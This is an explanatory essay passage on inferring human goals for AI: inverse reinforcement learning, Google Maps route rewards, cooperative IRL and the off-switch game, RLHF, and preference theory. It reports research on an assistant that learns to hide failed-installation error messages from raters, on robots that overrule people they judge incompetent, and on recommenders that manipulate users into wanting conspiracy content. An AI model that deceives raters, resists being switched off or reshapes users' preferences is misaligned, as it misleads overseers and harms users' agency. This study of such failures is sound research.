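The planner only needs Ruth's policy. A forecast that she will pass exit 12 one evening in ten is equally good whether she is daydreaming or going to the supermarket. Skalse and Abate make the same point about inverse reinforcement learning in general. Researchers who use it to understand a person need that person's true intentions, but engineers who use it to imitate somebody only need an inferred reward that helps the imitation.

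The company needs only part of Ruth's reward function. Suppose the motorway is both the shortest and the quickest way home. The company then can't learn from years of her trips how much extra distance she would accept to save a minute. The car needs that information when roadworks close the motorway and it must choose between a short, slow road through the town and a long, quick ring road. How much she dislikes tolls is irrelevant if neither road has one.

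Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that will run in city streets. The streets have different dynamics, so the car needs the drivers' reward. Hao and colleagues first use a normalisation, much like the anchor that economists use, to pick one of the rewards compatible with the demonstrations. They then estimate that reward and its consequences in the new environment together, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in the initial reward estimate. Joint estimation can't correct a wrong normalisation, because with unlimited data it would reach the same answer as estimating the two in sequence.

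The app has the hardest task. If Ruth is noisily rational with β = 1, her odds of 9 to 1 mean that exit 12 is better for her by about 2.2 units every evening, and each trip to exit 13 is an error. But perhaps she always takes the best exit given things the app can't see, such as an empty fridge, and each trip to exit 13 was the right choice. As with Zurcher's engines, the two models give the same probabilities for everything in the records, so the planner can use either. But an app based on the first model would warn Ruth whenever she seemed about to drive on, while an app based on the second would never warn her.

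Other evidence could help, such as whether Ruth turns round at exit 13 or comes home with shopping. Using it requires assumptions about how she behaves after making a mistake, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A chess tutor has an easier job because the rules supply the goal. Rawat and Rust use chess as an example of a problem in which nobody has to infer the reward, since winning scores a point, losing costs one and drawing counts for nothing. A program can find a learner's blunders by searching for better moves, without inferring what the learner wants. It would go wrong only with somebody who had another goal, such as a parent letting a child win.

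### Predicting routes for Google Maps

Recommending routes is mostly a matter of copying drivers. Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, estimated the Google Maps reward function mentioned earlier. The 16 to 24% improvement in its routes is an improvement in predicting which routes drivers take. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the driver's actual route exactly. Their worldwide model for cars was right for 49.6% of trips, a relative improvement of 16% over the 42.8% achieved using predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. Recommending the fastest route was right for 38.9%. The 24% improvement is for mopeds and scooters in a smaller set of cities.

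If many drivers avoid a good road because they don't know about it, a model that avoids it too will score better. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns some rewards that don't reflect what travellers prefer. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some routes may match the model's because the driver followed the app's earlier advice. None of this matters much for somebody who wants to travel the way other people do.

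They learned a reward rather than a policy mainly for practical reasons. The road network has about 200 million states, and the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going, so a policy would need separate entries for every destination. A reward needs only one number for each stretch of road, which the company can store in advance and combine with an ordinary route-finding program. This makes it a very good example for sceptics who regard a cost function as a compact way to write down a policy.

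Some of the numbers clearly aren't preferences. The map data wrongly marked a stretch of road in Nottingham as private property because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned to give that stretch a large bonus. The bonus compensates for the map error, and it produces good routes as long as the map and the gate stay as they are. If somebody corrected the map but left the bonus in place, the app might start sending people out of their way to use that stretch.

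### Assistants that are uncertain about the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both act. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions and updates them as it watches the human. Its objective is always to get the human what the human wants. In simpler schemes, a robot that learns from its owner's morning routine that coffee is good might try to get coffee for itself.

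Their main example is about office supplies. Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value of a paperclip to the human, and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. At the start, the robot considers every θ equally likely, so the mean of θ is 0.5. Making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 of either is worth 45 on average.

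Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who cares only about the next two items will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead gives up 0.02 and makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The best demonstration therefore differs from the behaviour that would be best if the robot weren't there. In this example, the human should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

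Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions. Robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations by an expert who collected as much reward as possible. In one case with two good areas, the teacher visited both, but the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else.

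They also proved that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should act as if its average estimate were true. Uncertainty therefore changes its behaviour only while it can still learn, by giving it a reason to ask, watch or wait. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies this to a robot that can act at once or first give a human the chance to switch it off. Suppose an action would be worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human knows the action's value and switches the robot off when it is −10, waiting is worth 6 on average. A robot that was certain the action was good would gain nothing by waiting.

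The human has to be reasonably competent, though. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is less than 2 once e exceeds 0.4. A robot that underestimates people's competence will overrule them, so it needs a good behavioural model even if it is uncertain about the goal. The robot must also know whether people are trying to teach it. If Ruth absent-mindedly drives to exit 13 and her car treats the trip as a lesson, it will learn something false. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve such games without assuming that the human is rational, but the robot still needs some account of how the human's actions depend on the goal.

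### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by asking them to compare outputs. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose the better of two responses many thousands of times. The developers fit a reward function to these choices and train the model to produce responses that score highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that in a newer method, direct preference optimisation, developers train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward function, but the objective is the same.

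This is goal inference with a behavioural model, and the model is nearly always noisy rationality. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the probability that somebody prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

where G is the total reward of everything that happens in A or B. If the formula is right and people see everything that happens, unlimited comparisons determine G up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. Comparisons can also cover outcomes that people never bring about themselves. The maker of the app could ask Ruth whether she would rather be home on time or ten minutes later with groceries. Her answer would help to explain her trips to exit 13, provided that she knows what she wants and says so.

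The formula treats every error as random. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time because it looks more thorough. With β = 1, the formula assigns the longer answer a reward about 0.4 higher, and training on that reward will make answers longer. Adding more raters with the same habit would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Lang and colleagues study raters who see only part of what happened. In their example, an assistant installs software, the installation fails, and the assistant can hide the error message. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, whether or not the message is visible. A rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 75% chance that the installation worked, so they value a log without errors at 0.5. The hidden failure therefore looks better than a visible one by 1.5, and with β =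 1 the rater prefers it 82% of the time. A rater who knew about both failures would choose each half the time. The training procedure treats the raters' choices as if they had seen everything, so it assigns a higher reward to hiding errors.

Such training can go wrong in two ways. The assistant may make its work look better than it is, as here, or it may perform worse in order to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, any policy that is best by the raters' judgements but not actually best does at least one of these. Their own experiments are small, but they cite 2024 studies by Denison and others and by Wen and others, in which language models learned to deceive people who saw only part of the outcome or had little time to check it.

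A developer who knows what raters believe about the things they can't see can account for those beliefs, and doing so improved the results in Lang and colleagues' experiments. In some cases this recovers the correct reward completely. In others, different rewards would produce exactly the same comparisons, so collecting more of them wouldn't help. Showing raters more of the outcome, where possible, is probably better because it doesn't depend on guessing what they believe.

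### Whether there are settled preferences to find

So far the discussion has assumed that Ruth has preferences to discover. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of comparisons to *revealed preference theory* in economics, which derives people's preferences from their choices. Economists disagree about what those preferences are. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish behaviourists, who think preferences only redescribe behaviour, from mentalists, who think preferences are as real as electrons. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists, as a realist about goals would.

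The economist Amartya Sen attacked the behaviourist version in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives or norms. In a standard example, a dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one. The guest's preference between an apple and nothing seems to reverse, but the choices make sense to anyone who knows that taking the last apple is rude.

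Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies to a related objection, that the theory tacitly relies on what people believe. She accepts that economists need some knowledge of people's minds to describe the options people choose between, but argues that once the options are described correctly, a preference can still be just a pattern in behaviour. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, the guest is consistent. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objection that a pattern in people's choices can't explain those choices. She argues that it can, by bringing many choices under one description.

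These are good defences of the theory as a tool for predicting and explaining choices, but they help less with building an assistant. Thoma's concession means that an assistant can't learn preferences from behaviour alone, since it also needs to know how people see their options. An assistant that is supposed to correct mistakes also has to treat some choices as departures from what the person wants. If a preference is only a pattern in the person's choices, it includes the mistakes.

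Economists who study people's mistakes try to infer what people prefer by working out what they would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this pictures a perfectly rational person trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory describes such an inner person or explains where its preferences would come from.

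In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and then asked what price they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Already owning the mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so at least one of these values seems mistaken, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. This doesn't show whether the mistake was choosing an apple or choosing a chocolate bar.

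Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. When energy suppliers sell an identical product at different prices, customers who pay more than necessary have made a mistake whatever they were thinking, because they could have had the same thing for less. Ruth would have made an equally clear mistake if she had meant to leave at exit 12 and missed the sign. But if she likes the drive past exit 13 when she is relaxed and regrets it when she is tired, her case is more like the mug example.

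Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that reconstructing people's preferences doesn't require assuming a perfectly rational agent inside them. One can simply ask which preferences would make a person's attitudes fit together. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone can't determine the price of the mug. A student would be coherent whether they consistently valued it at $3.12, $5 or $7.12. An assistant selling the mug for the student would have to ask them for a price or follow a rule that didn't come from their choices.

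### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and others propose that AI systems should follow the norms of a role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that some values can't be traded against each other at any fixed rate. Someone choosing between two careers may have no settled preference, and in that case a reward function would represent a preference the person doesn't have. A good assistant would help the person understand the options and leave the choice open.

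They also think developers misdescribe their current practice. A rater who judges which of two responses better follows instructions is applying a standard, as a teacher does when marking an essay, and might have no personal use for either response. Comparison-based training therefore already teaches models the norms of a role, and the comparisons are evidence about those norms. They accept that learning a reward is reasonable for narrow tasks like planning a trip or buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh time against comfort or quality against cost.

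The proposal works well for Ruth's app. A good passenger who sees her approaching exit 12 in the wrong lane says "Isn't this your exit?" and drops the subject if she says she is going shopping. The passenger doesn't need to know how often her detours are mistakes, because a reminder does almost no harm and leaves the decision to her. A self-driving car that gets no answer still has to take one exit or the other, so it needs an estimate of what she wants.

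Using norms doesn't avoid the problems of inference either, because developers have to learn the norms from people's judgements. An assistant that hides an error message can deceive a rater who asks "was this assistant honest and helpful?" just as easily as one who asks "which do I prefer?" People also disagree about norms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone affected negotiate them, and that different systems be allowed to follow different norms. This avoids combining everyone's preferences into a single scale, but leaves open who takes part and what happens when they can't agree.

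Several 2026 papers would let such standards override what people want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows this in some circumstances, to support people's relationships and institutions. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, and that AI should follow what people would want on reflection, such as accuracy instead of flattery. Many people would probably agree about flattery, but in less obvious cases it is harder to work out what somebody would want on reflection than what they want now, and there is less behaviour to check the answer against.

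Infante and colleagues draw a comparison with a parent who limits a small child's chocolate. The parent may be doing the right thing, but is overruling a real desire rather than correcting a mistake. There may also be good reasons for an assistant to hide a chocolate bar from an adult, but its designers shouldn't say this helps the adult get what they really want unless they have evidence that it does.

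### Assistants that change what people want

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human's reward stays fixed while the robot learns it. Comparison-based training makes a similar assumption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that the comparisons record what people thought when the developers collected them, and that the finished model doesn't update them as its users change. The model may cause some of those changes.

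Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate the danger in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to Bob by his original preferences, and each later one is worth 100 by his new ones. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him if it expects to interact with him at least three times. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

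The system could keep judging everything by Bob's original preferences, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when it learned them, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to prevent him from changing his mind. Shortening the period over which the system plans helps in some cases, because the benefits of influence often come later than its drawbacks, but it can also encourage kinds of influence that bring quick benefits.

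Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that allow for changing preferences. Each either rewarded undesirable influence in some situations or was so cautious that it often kept the system from acting. They doubt that a perfect objective exists, since the formal description leaves out what matters. If Bob had disliked exercise at first and later been glad of it, the same numbers could describe an influence most people would welcome. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends whose wishes change, without a theory of which wishes should count.

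*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that how well a system satisfies people's stated preferences doesn't show whether it respects their agency or gets compliance by shaping what they want. Accurate predictions don't show this either. Once Bob wants only conspiracy theories, he is easy to please and to predict, so a system that has manipulated him may appear to understand him very well. Developers could detect some of this influence by giving an assistant to a random half of the people who ask for it and comparing what the two groups want a few months later. A difference would show that the assistant had changed people's preferences, but the two groups might well disagree about whether people should welcome the change.
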